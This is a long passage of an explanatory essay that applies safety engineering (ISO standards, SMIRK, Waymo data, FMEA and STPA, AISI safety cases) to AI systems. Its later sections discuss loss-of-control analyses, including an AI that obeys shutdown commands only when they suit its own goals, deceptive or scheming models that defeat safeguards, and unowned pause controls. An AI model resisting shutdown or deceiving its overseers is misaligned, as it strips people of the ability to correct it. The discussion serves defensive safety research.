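One response was to restrict a system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A developer who excludes snow has to show that the car will detect snow and stop safely, but not that it can drive in it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with the protection limits of a nuclear plant. Operators keep pressure, temperature and flow within a region that engineers have shown to be safe, so nobody has to track everything that happens in the core.

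A system can be dangerous even when it is inside its domain and nothing has broken. A camera and its software may work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so ISO developed a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise from the intended function. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Engineers look for situations that could trigger dangerous behaviour, and they change the design if the risk is too high. They then test the system in the dangerous situations they know about and search for others. They add each new one to the known list, and stop searching when they estimate that the chance of meeting another is small enough.

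That last estimate is the weakest part, because it concerns situations that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 covers misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but not deliberate attacks.

### Safety cases and the slow aviation standard

UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, bases the assurance of autonomous vehicles on a safety case. Philip Koopman, who spoke at SafeAI in 2019 about listing what a self-driving car may encounter, led the drafting. UL 4600 gives developers a long list of topics their case must address but lets them choose the evidence, and it sets no pass mark for safety. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard.

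These documents give more detail on what a developer must show than on how to show it. The University of York tried to fill this gap with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. A team that follows it produces 34 pieces of documentation, including data requirements, test results and the arguments that connect them.

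Aviation has moved more slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist people, and extended it in 2024 to systems that share tasks with them. The guidance relies on "learning assurance", a set of checks on data and training that partly replaces tracing requirements through to code. In November 2025 EASA published a first regulatory proposal.

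According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two standards bodies set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlined what a new standard would need, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The officers listed there come from Airbus, Thales and other aviation organisations, and none from an alignment group or a frontier developer. The committee also plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027, so the first edition probably won't fully cover this technique, which AI companies use to shape their models' behaviour.

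| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in cars | Published 2011, revised 2018 |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Published 2011 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in cars without a malfunction | Published 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Published 2020, revised since |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published 2024 |
| AMLAS | Safety cases for learned components | Published 2021 |
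| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Extended 2024, regulatory proposal 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft in October 2026 |

### A pedestrian detector, from hazard to monitor

Borg and colleagues, a group of Swedish researchers and engineers, used AMLAS to build a complete safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not written it. They deliberately chose an easy operational design domain: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

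1. *Scope.* At a workshop the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard when there was none, which engineers call ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom the system has missed, but has no chance to counteract sudden braking. The safety requirement was therefore to brake if, and only if, the car was about to hit a pedestrian.
2. *Requirements for the learned component.* If the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the detector must recognise it if it is a pedestrian. The component must also reject objects that look unlike its training data. The team set numerical limits for both types of error.
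3. *Data.* The images had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight simulated people and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.
4. *Training.* The developers trained the detector on three of the people and used two others for their own tests.
5. *Verification.* Engineers from another company, who had not worked on the detector, tested it on the remaining three: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.
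6. *Deployment.* The team tested the detector in the simulated car together with a runtime monitor. The monitor is a second neural network that compresses each image and tries to rebuild it. If the result differs too much from the original, the system treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake.

The independent engineers obtained these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
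|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector exceeded the limit on false detections until the team added the monitor. But the monitor raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, presumably because he looked too different from the three people in the training images. The monitor worked as intended, but it rejected someone especially likely to be standing in a road. SMIRK also keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once, so a single such error can prevent it from braking.

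Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last limit in the table is looser than the one they originally wrote. The original limit allowed two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, and the complete system had them in 2.3%. The 93% limit came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that it was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. Readers can find these problems because the team published the whole case, which is a good argument for publishing safety cases.

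In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in all but two, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. It never braked for cones or other simple shapes. These results are little evidence of how it would perform on a real road, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### How many miles without a death

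A simpler approach would be to drive a car for long enough and count the deaths. In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far that would have to be. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The calculation behind the 3/n bound gives the number of miles without a death, n, that would show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse:

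n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance falls slightly, to 272 million miles, at the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles reported in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

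Those miles must include no deaths. With one death, the same level of confidence would take about 430 million miles, and with two, about 570 million. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Strictly speaking, a major software update would also restart the count, since different software drove the earlier miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before putting their cars on sale.

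### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven about that far. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This still does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo's total combines many versions of its software.

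Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was in a collision and anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault, and compares the rate with that of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
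| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over this distance, and Waymo had about 180. The human estimate includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. In some of its safety tests, Waymo compares its system with an alert, sober driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them.

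The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police, the researchers found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies have to report their crashes but do not publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

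Before releasing a car, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. The main claim of the safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Staff divide up the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria for them, and assess each new version's hardware, driving behaviour and operations against those criteria. Waymo uses crash data later to check the whole process, not to make the release decision.

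Waymo's evidence on deaths comes partly from simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo has explained how its safety case works but, unlike the SMIRK team, does not appear to have published the case itself. The low crash rate is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but it can't show how much of that is due to the safety case, because there is no similar company without one to compare.

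### Closed lanes and a narrower permit

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had involved no collisions or injuries.

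Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, the second such halt in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also recalled cars (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

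This is consistent with the figure of 82%, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too little for a comparison, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't add to a count of injuries. The regulator acted on a hazard before it caused an accident, which is the purpose of hazard analysis. The reports mention no broken part, so this looks like the type of problem that ISO 21448 addresses, in which a system works as built but cannot handle a situation it meets. Construction work is a common situation. Either the search for dangerous situations missed some form of it, or the tests overstated how well the cars handled it.

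The operational design domain also allowed a limited response. California could remove freeways from Waymo's permit without stopping its city service, because the company and the regulator both described the service by where the cars drive.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

Some of these methods would work for language models with little change. A developer can derive the test from hazards, as the SMIRK team did, rather than from whichever benchmark is available. It can have a separate team run the final test on data that the model's builders have never used. It can also release a system for a few uses and add more as evidence accumulates, much as Waymo started on city streets and later added freeways.

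A bounded domain is harder to transfer to general-purpose models, because their makers don't know where customers will use them. A company that builds a narrow product, such as an assistant that summarises medical notes, can define one. Aviation avoids this problem because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of assurance on the company that builds the final product, which usually knows much less about the model than its developer does.

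A monitor like SMIRK's would also be hard to use with a language model. It detects images unlike those in a small, controlled training set, but a language model has trained on a large share of everything people have written, and a dangerous request may look ordinary. ISO 21448 excludes attacks, so it doesn't cover users who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. Alignment researchers worry that the model itself might also try to defeat them.

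AI alignment has no close equivalent to crash statistics either. A crash happens at a known time and place, American rules require companies to report it, and the number of crashes per mile can be compared with that of human drivers. There is no agreed unit of exposure for chatbots, since one conversation may be a request for a recipe and another may last for weeks and affect a person's mental health. The harm may appear long after the conversation, and often no one reports it to the developer. For the disasters that alignment researchers fear most, it would be unacceptable to wait for enough cases to calculate a rate.

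The regulator's remedy of taking cars off the freeway may apply to language models better than the statistics do. A developer can similarly withdraw a model's ability to run code, send messages or spend money while leaving the rest of the service available.

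## Hazard analysis applied to language models and AI agents

A developer can withdraw a model's power to spend money in time to prevent harm only if someone has already worked out how that power might cause it. Engineers do this through hazard analysis, and researchers have tried two of its procedures on AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each part of a system could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for commands that could be dangerous even if nothing has broken.

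### Scoring failures with FMEA

FMEA is the older procedure, and engineers have used it on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps:

1. List everything the system has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong (the failure modes).
3. Work out the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
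4. Find the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur.
5. List the controls that could detect it and score detection.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, which lies between 1 and 1,000.
7. Recommend improvements, starting with the highest numbers.

Engineers normally give the failures that are hardest to notice a detection score of 10, which moves them up the list. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, probably by mistake, and scoring that way would move these failures down.

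### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

Nancy Leveson developed STPA for accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the spacecraft had very sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and unfolding the legs set off a false signal. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, so a list of broken parts would not have included the cause.

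In STPA, analysts treat safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller acts on its current picture of the process, which in the lander's case was wrong. The analysis has four steps.

1. *Losses and hazards.* Analysts list the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as deaths or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard. A wind blowing towards a city is not, because the plant's designers cannot control it. Each hazard, turned round, gives a safety constraint, such as "the plant must not release radioactive material".
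2. *Control structure.* They draw a diagram of the controllers, with commands running down and feedback running up. It can include managers and regulators as well as machines.
3. *Unsafe control actions.* For every command, they look for circumstances in which four things would be dangerous: not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.
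4. *Loss scenarios.* They work out why a controller might do one of these things, or why a safe command might have no effect.

Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method. Analysts have to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard is meant to catch it, because the safeguard may fail. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found every cause that older methods found, and many more, with fewer resources. But it is their own method, and their handbook refers readers only to workshop presentations for the evidence. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and treats the resources it requires as the main constraint on its use.

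### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, finds the order and tells a payment service to pay. It is allowed to pay claims of up to $100 on its own if a photograph shows damage. It sends larger claims, with a short summary, to a human supervisor, who approves or rejects them. The supervisor can also pause the agent and gets a report of all refunds the next morning.

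An FMEA team might produce the following table. All the scores are imaginary.

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the refund | Pays twice | The payment service is slow, so the agent tries again | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| Refer large claims | Pays $900 without asking | The agent misreads the amount | 7 | 2 | 5 | 70 |
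| Judge the claim | Pays a claim that the policy excludes | The agent misreads the policy | 2 | 5 | 6 | 60 |
| Find the order | Opens another customer's order | Two customers have the same name | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

The team would deal with double payments first. If the payment service refused a second refund for the same order, the occurrence score might fall to 1 and the total to 15. FMEA leads to this sort of repair quickly, but multiplying the scores can rank a severe failure too low. A leak of every customer's bank details might score 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, for a total of 30, which would put it at the bottom of the table.

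An STPA team would start with two losses: the shop loses money, or customers lose money that the shop owes them. The matching hazards are that the shop pays refunds it does not owe (H-1) and that it fails to pay refunds it does owe (H-2). The supervisor controls the agent, and the agent controls the payment service. The team would then go through the commands, including these two:

| | Agent tells the service to pay | Supervisor pauses the agent |
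|---|---|---|
| Not given | The item arrived broken and the agent does not pay (H-2) | The agent is paying a run of false claims and the supervisor does not pause it (H-1) |
| Given | The agent pays for an item that arrived intact (H-1) | The claims are genuine and nobody else can handle them (H-2) |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked a returned item (H-1) | The supervisor acts only after the agent has paid the false claims (H-1) |
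| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single payment | The supervisor lifts the pause before anyone has fixed the problem (H-1) |

The last step is to ask why a supervisor would fail to pause the agent. Suppose a gang sends 300 claims for $90 each, with convincing photographs of damage. The agent follows the policy and settles five claims a minute, so the shop loses $27,000 in an hour. The payment service works properly, and the supervisor deals promptly with every claim over $100, but doesn't pause the agent because none of the false claims reaches a person. An FMEA team could think of this fraud too, but it would probably score one false claim at a time, and each one costs the shop only $90.

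One remedy is to alert the supervisor when refunds pass $2,000 in an hour. The gang's 23rd claim would trigger the alert. If the supervisor took ten minutes to respond, the agent would pay another 50 claims, and the shop would lose $6,570. If the agent stopped automatically and waited for the supervisor, the shop would lose $2,070, but a false alarm would then delay refunds to honest customers, which is the other hazard.

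Beginners often get stuck at this step. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal scheme to guide them and to help reviewers find gaps. It divides scenarios into four groups. For the pause command, the first group could include a supervisor who sees the alert but takes it for a holiday rush, and the second an alert that never arrives. In the third, the supervisor could press "pause" but the command goes to a different copy of the agent. In the fourth, the agent could stop, but the payment service still pays 100 refunds that were already in its queue.

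### How two analysts could disagree

In the FMEA, a second analyst might rate double payments 2 for detection instead of 5, because the payment service keeps a log. Their overall score would then fall from 90 to 36, moving them from the shop's most urgent problem to its least urgent.

In the STPA, the first analyst might include only the agent, the payment service and the supervisor. The second might add the supervisor's manager, who rewards staff for clearing claims quickly, and would then notice that a hurried supervisor may approve a $900 claim after reading only the agent's summary. The alert would not prevent this. Both analyses would be reasonable, since the analyst decides what the system includes.

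Disagreement over whether a signal is a command or feedback matters less, because Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will usually find the same problem one step later.

### OpenAI's hazard table for Codex

OpenAI tried hazard analysis on Codex, a code-writing language model available through the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) based their approach on system hazard analysis, a standard engineering procedure, and took their probability levels from a US military safety standard. Heidy Khlaaf did the work while at OpenAI, with four OpenAI employees. By December 2022, when she published a summary under the same title (Khlaaf, 2022), she was an engineering director at Trail of Bits, a software security company.

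Engineers usually know roughly what their machine can do before they start a hazard analysis. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues tested it first. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four. It could write a single function but not plan a program that needed several modules, and it failed every task that involved processes running at the same time. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

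They also wrote new severity categories, because the usual ones did not cover harms such as discrimination or manipulation. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They published three sample entries:

| Hazard | Rating | Proposed controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious groups build weapons or aerospace systems more easily | 1E | Limits on how much code users can request and how complex it is | 3E |
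| Codex writes code that is biased against some groups | 2B | Usage rules, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has one | 2B | Security tools, further training, documentation | 2C |

Under the framework's rules, a 2B hazard is unacceptable, and the developer must stop operations and fix it immediately. A 2C hazard is "undesirable", and senior managers must decide whether to accept it. Two of the three hazards would therefore have needed a decision from senior managers even with all the controls in place. Khlaaf and colleagues do not report any such decision, though they describe the table as a simplified illustration.

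In the first entry, the controls lower the severity from catastrophic to major, which is odd because a limit on requests does not make a weapon less deadly. It would more naturally lower the probability, but that was already at the bottom of the scale. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how far any control reduces the ratings is an open question, so the ratings in the last column are estimates. The "improbable" rating also depended on Codex's weaknesses, and the researchers expected the risk to grow as models improved.

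They classed the third hazard as an alignment problem because the model's behaviour departs from what the user wants. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly may follow bad code with more bad code, even if it could write better code. The table lists a rating, controls and a way to check them for this problem, like any other hazard. This is a clear case of an AI company applying engineers' methods to an alignment problem, though a mild one.

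### Thirty practitioners' first impressions

Rismani and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google Research, studied how people in the industry reacted to such methods. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. None was an expert in safety engineering. The interviewer explained FMEA using a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique, taking about five minutes for each, and discussed each method with the participant for ten minutes.

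Most participants liked the structure of FMEA and STPA. Their own methods varied from project to project, and they had no agreed definition of risk. They found FMEA more familiar but thought it did little to account for the people who use a system. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they stand to lose.

Participants were less sure how to apply either method to a general-purpose model. A large model has no separate parts with separate functions, so it is hard to list its functions for an FMEA or draw a control structure inside it. *RL-STPA* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty by reinterpreting STPA's steps for neural networks that learned to control something by trial and error. Participants also questioned how either method would work for a language model with many uses, or none yet. The refund agent doesn't have this problem because the shop has given it one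 job.

They also had doubts about their employers, which rewarded product teams for launches that a risk assessment could delay. One manager said the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants were interested in STPA only if they could see concrete evidence that it worked. In an earlier study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

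These reactions explain why companies may be slow to adopt the methods, but they are weak evidence about the methods themselves. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) says newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor, but the participants had only a five-minute introduction. The study also provides little evidence about alignment researchers, because its participants worked on social and ethical risks.

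### A checklist for loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied STPA to loss of control, a concern much closer to alignment research. AI safety researchers use the term for many things, from the sudden escape of a superhuman AI to people's slowly growing dependence on machines. Barrett and colleagues thought STPA might help organise these meanings, because its users already think of accidents as failures of control. Richard Mallah, an organiser of the AISafety workshops, provided the original research question.

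They considered one simple arrangement, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI, as with the refund agent and its supervisor. They went through the control loop and listed what could go wrong at each point because of the AI. Some causes are human or institutional. For example, the AI may work faster than its supervisors can follow, or regulators may not have set any limits for the supervisors to enforce. Analysts can use the resulting table as prompts during an ordinary STPA.

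One entry in the checklist concerns a shutdown command given to an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals. Yudkowsky illustrated the same problem with his robot and the cauldron. An analyst should check whether the off switch depends on the AI's cooperation. The analyst cannot use the checklist to estimate how likely a model is to have such goals, and Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not try to address alignment.

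Barrett and colleagues suggest that STPA could cope with a deceptive AI, since engineers already use it on systems that include people, who can also deceive. These systems include large companies, where one chief executive directs thousands of employees who together know far more than the executive does. Barrett and colleagues concede that an AI's speed and the scale on which it could deceive might make this comparison unreliable. They also suggest that if nobody could design a workable control structure for a superintelligence, the attempt would at least show that nobody should build such an AI.

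The study leaves out groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, AI systems that supervise other processes, and people who deliberately undermine control. These include many of the cases that worry alignment researchers most. Barrett and colleagues also did not compare their framework with one based on another method.

### Controls with no named owner

Six months later, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a whole organisation, a hypothetical frontier developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. They based the company on published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. Sean Fillingham had also worked on the Barrett study. The other authors were independent or worked at the University of Oxford or SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

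They rejected FMEA because it analyses failures of individual parts. They used STPA and two related methods. In STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts read a description of how an organisation is supposed to work and look for missing controllers, commands and feedback. In FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), they look for ways ordinary variation in people's work could combine to cause an accident.

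The STECA analysis covered 21 control relationships and produced about 50 points on which the public description was incomplete or inconsistent. Four controls had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of AI, and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model if people lose confidence in it
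- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so outsiders can reasonably expect to see who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents did not identify who sets the rules for four technical safeguards, such as the restricted environment in which an agent runs. If no one is responsible for those rules, they may go out of date unnoticed.

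Most strikingly, Carlucci and colleagues found no one named as having authority to reduce a new model's use, although an executive may allow staff to use it temporarily before a full audit. Their own table weakens this claim, because it also gives the executive the power to "authorise or restrict" how widely the company deploys models. The firmer finding is that nobody has the named job of pausing a model that is already in use.

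Carlucci and colleagues note that these are gaps in the public record, so a company may have assigned all of these jobs without announcing it.

### Late shutdowns and gradual drift

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues modelled three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent itself. One unsafe control action was a shutdown command that comes after the agent has done harm. This could happen because a warning arrives late, or because staff recognise the danger at once but need approval to act.

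They had a language model write about 250 loss scenarios and a second copy group them into about 30 types, then reviewed the results themselves. They warn that using the model may have influenced which scenarios they considered. "Who Analyses the Analyser?" addresses the same problem by applying STPA to AI tools that help people carry out STPA, on the grounds that such tools are themselves relevant to safety.

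The FRAM analysis produced four patterns in which safeguards weaken without any failure. In one, staff grant exceptions, delete rules that have never caught anything and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision is sensible but reduces safety, and the decisions affect every layer at the same time. This undermines defence in depth, because the layers may eventually all miss the same problem. In another, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and ends up checking whether the two agree instead of judging the code independently. The same happens to the refund supervisor who relies on the agent's summary.

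These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no data showing that any of them occurs. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but the researchers had to rely on published descriptions. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it would not cover a scheming model. The researchers dropped two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic and one because it was an ordinary software problem.

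### No failure rates and no complete list

None of these analyses gives a failure rate. Carlucci and colleagues explain that there is no accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps with probabilities, and that no catastrophic case has happened yet. They also refused to rank their hazards, because a ranking would look more precise than the evidence allowed. Khlaaf and colleagues ranked theirs, but with categories that depended on expert judgement. A developer can therefore use hazard analysis to decide what to test or repair, but cannot use these studies to show that a model meets a numerical target like aviation's.

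No method guarantees a complete list of hazards either. Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. But an analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make a command unsafe, so a team analysing the refund agent could fill in every box of the table without thinking of the gang.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which at least record the analysts' judgements so that others can challenge them. None of the four studies had two teams analyse the same system independently, which would be a fairly easy way to find out how much the results vary.

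Better data would settle some of the other questions. Carlucci and colleagues would like developers to report, for example, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check and how many exceptions to the access rules have built up. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they suggest publishing only totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence.

### Whether developers acted on the results

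None of the four studies reports that a developer changed a product or procedure because of its findings. OpenAI was best placed to make such changes because the Codex analysis took place inside the company. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended choosing controls by the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", but they did not rank the controls or say which ones OpenAI adopted. They tested the model's capabilities before judging its risks, and frontier developers later published safety frameworks that take a similar approach, but this does not show that the earlier work led to them.

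Barrett et al. and Carlucci et al. worked outside the AI developers, so a company would have had to choose to act on their results. Some of the findings would be easy to address. For example, a developer could publish the job title of the person who can pause a deployed model, and what that person needs to see before doing so.

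## The UK AI Security Institute's safety-case programme and its staff

AI companies could ignore the hazard analyses that outsiders wrote for them. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with better access to those companies, took up another engineering method, the safety case. AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, grew out of a government taskforce in November 2023 and tests the most capable models, often before release. It has no legal power to make companies share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it depends on their goodwill. It also can't refuse a licence to a company with a poor safety case, as a nuclear regulator can, and can only try to persuade the company.

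### Safety cases for models that did not exist yet

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, led the programme. He had run safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and is best known for "debate", a proposal to supervise very capable AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls asking what he would do there if others already had model testing covered. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He started in April 2024, and research on safety cases for loss of control soon took up most of his time.

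When AISI announced this work in 2024, it took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which requires an argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for safety. The ministry demands such a case for equipment it buys. AISI wanted to write safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It thought that existing models were too weak to cause an irreversible loss of control, so testing their abilities was enough, but that stronger models would need other kinds of argument.

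Nobody could write a complete safety case for such a model. AISI therefore planned "sketches", detailed guesses at the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need. For example, if a developer relied on restrictions around a model, the sketch would specify how a hostile team should try to break them and what that team was allowed to do. AISI expected to get some details wrong, but thought people could find flaws in a detailed argument more easily than in a vague one.

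Its partners included Apollo Research; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy; Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that cannot be trusted; and two frontier developers. AISI was also talking to system safety researchers, whom it did not name.

### Two proposals from outside the institute

In March 2024, before Irving arrived, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had set out in *Safety Cases* four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. They compared the system to a robber who might steal a diamond:

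- *Inability.* The robber is an infant. The AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- *Control.* The robber is in jail. The AI might be capable of it, but the developer's restrictions prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness.* The robber does not steal. The AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference.* The head of a security company says the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser vouches for the system.

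They expected developers to move down this list as models improved. AISI's later work builds directly on their framework, according to Feakins and colleagues. Co-author David Krueger had also spent six months helping to set up the taskforce and the institute.

Clymer and colleagues borrowed a good deal from engineers, modelling their procedure on methods such as FMEA. Like STPA, though, it starts from unacceptable outcomes instead of parts. The developer then justifies its assumptions about where the system will run, divides the system into subsystems, and looks for ways each subsystem could by itself cause one of the outcomes. Finally, the developer looks for dangerous interactions between subsystems.

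Leveson had objected that safety cases often omit important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. An inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had raised a similar concern. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the decision-maker read it alongside the safety case, as in a trial.

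Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, focused more on how companies and governments might use the method. All five worked at GovAI. They distinguished a safety case, which concerns one system, from a safety framework, which is a company's policy for all its systems. A developer that bases a safety case on having followed its framework also has to explain why following it makes the system safe enough.

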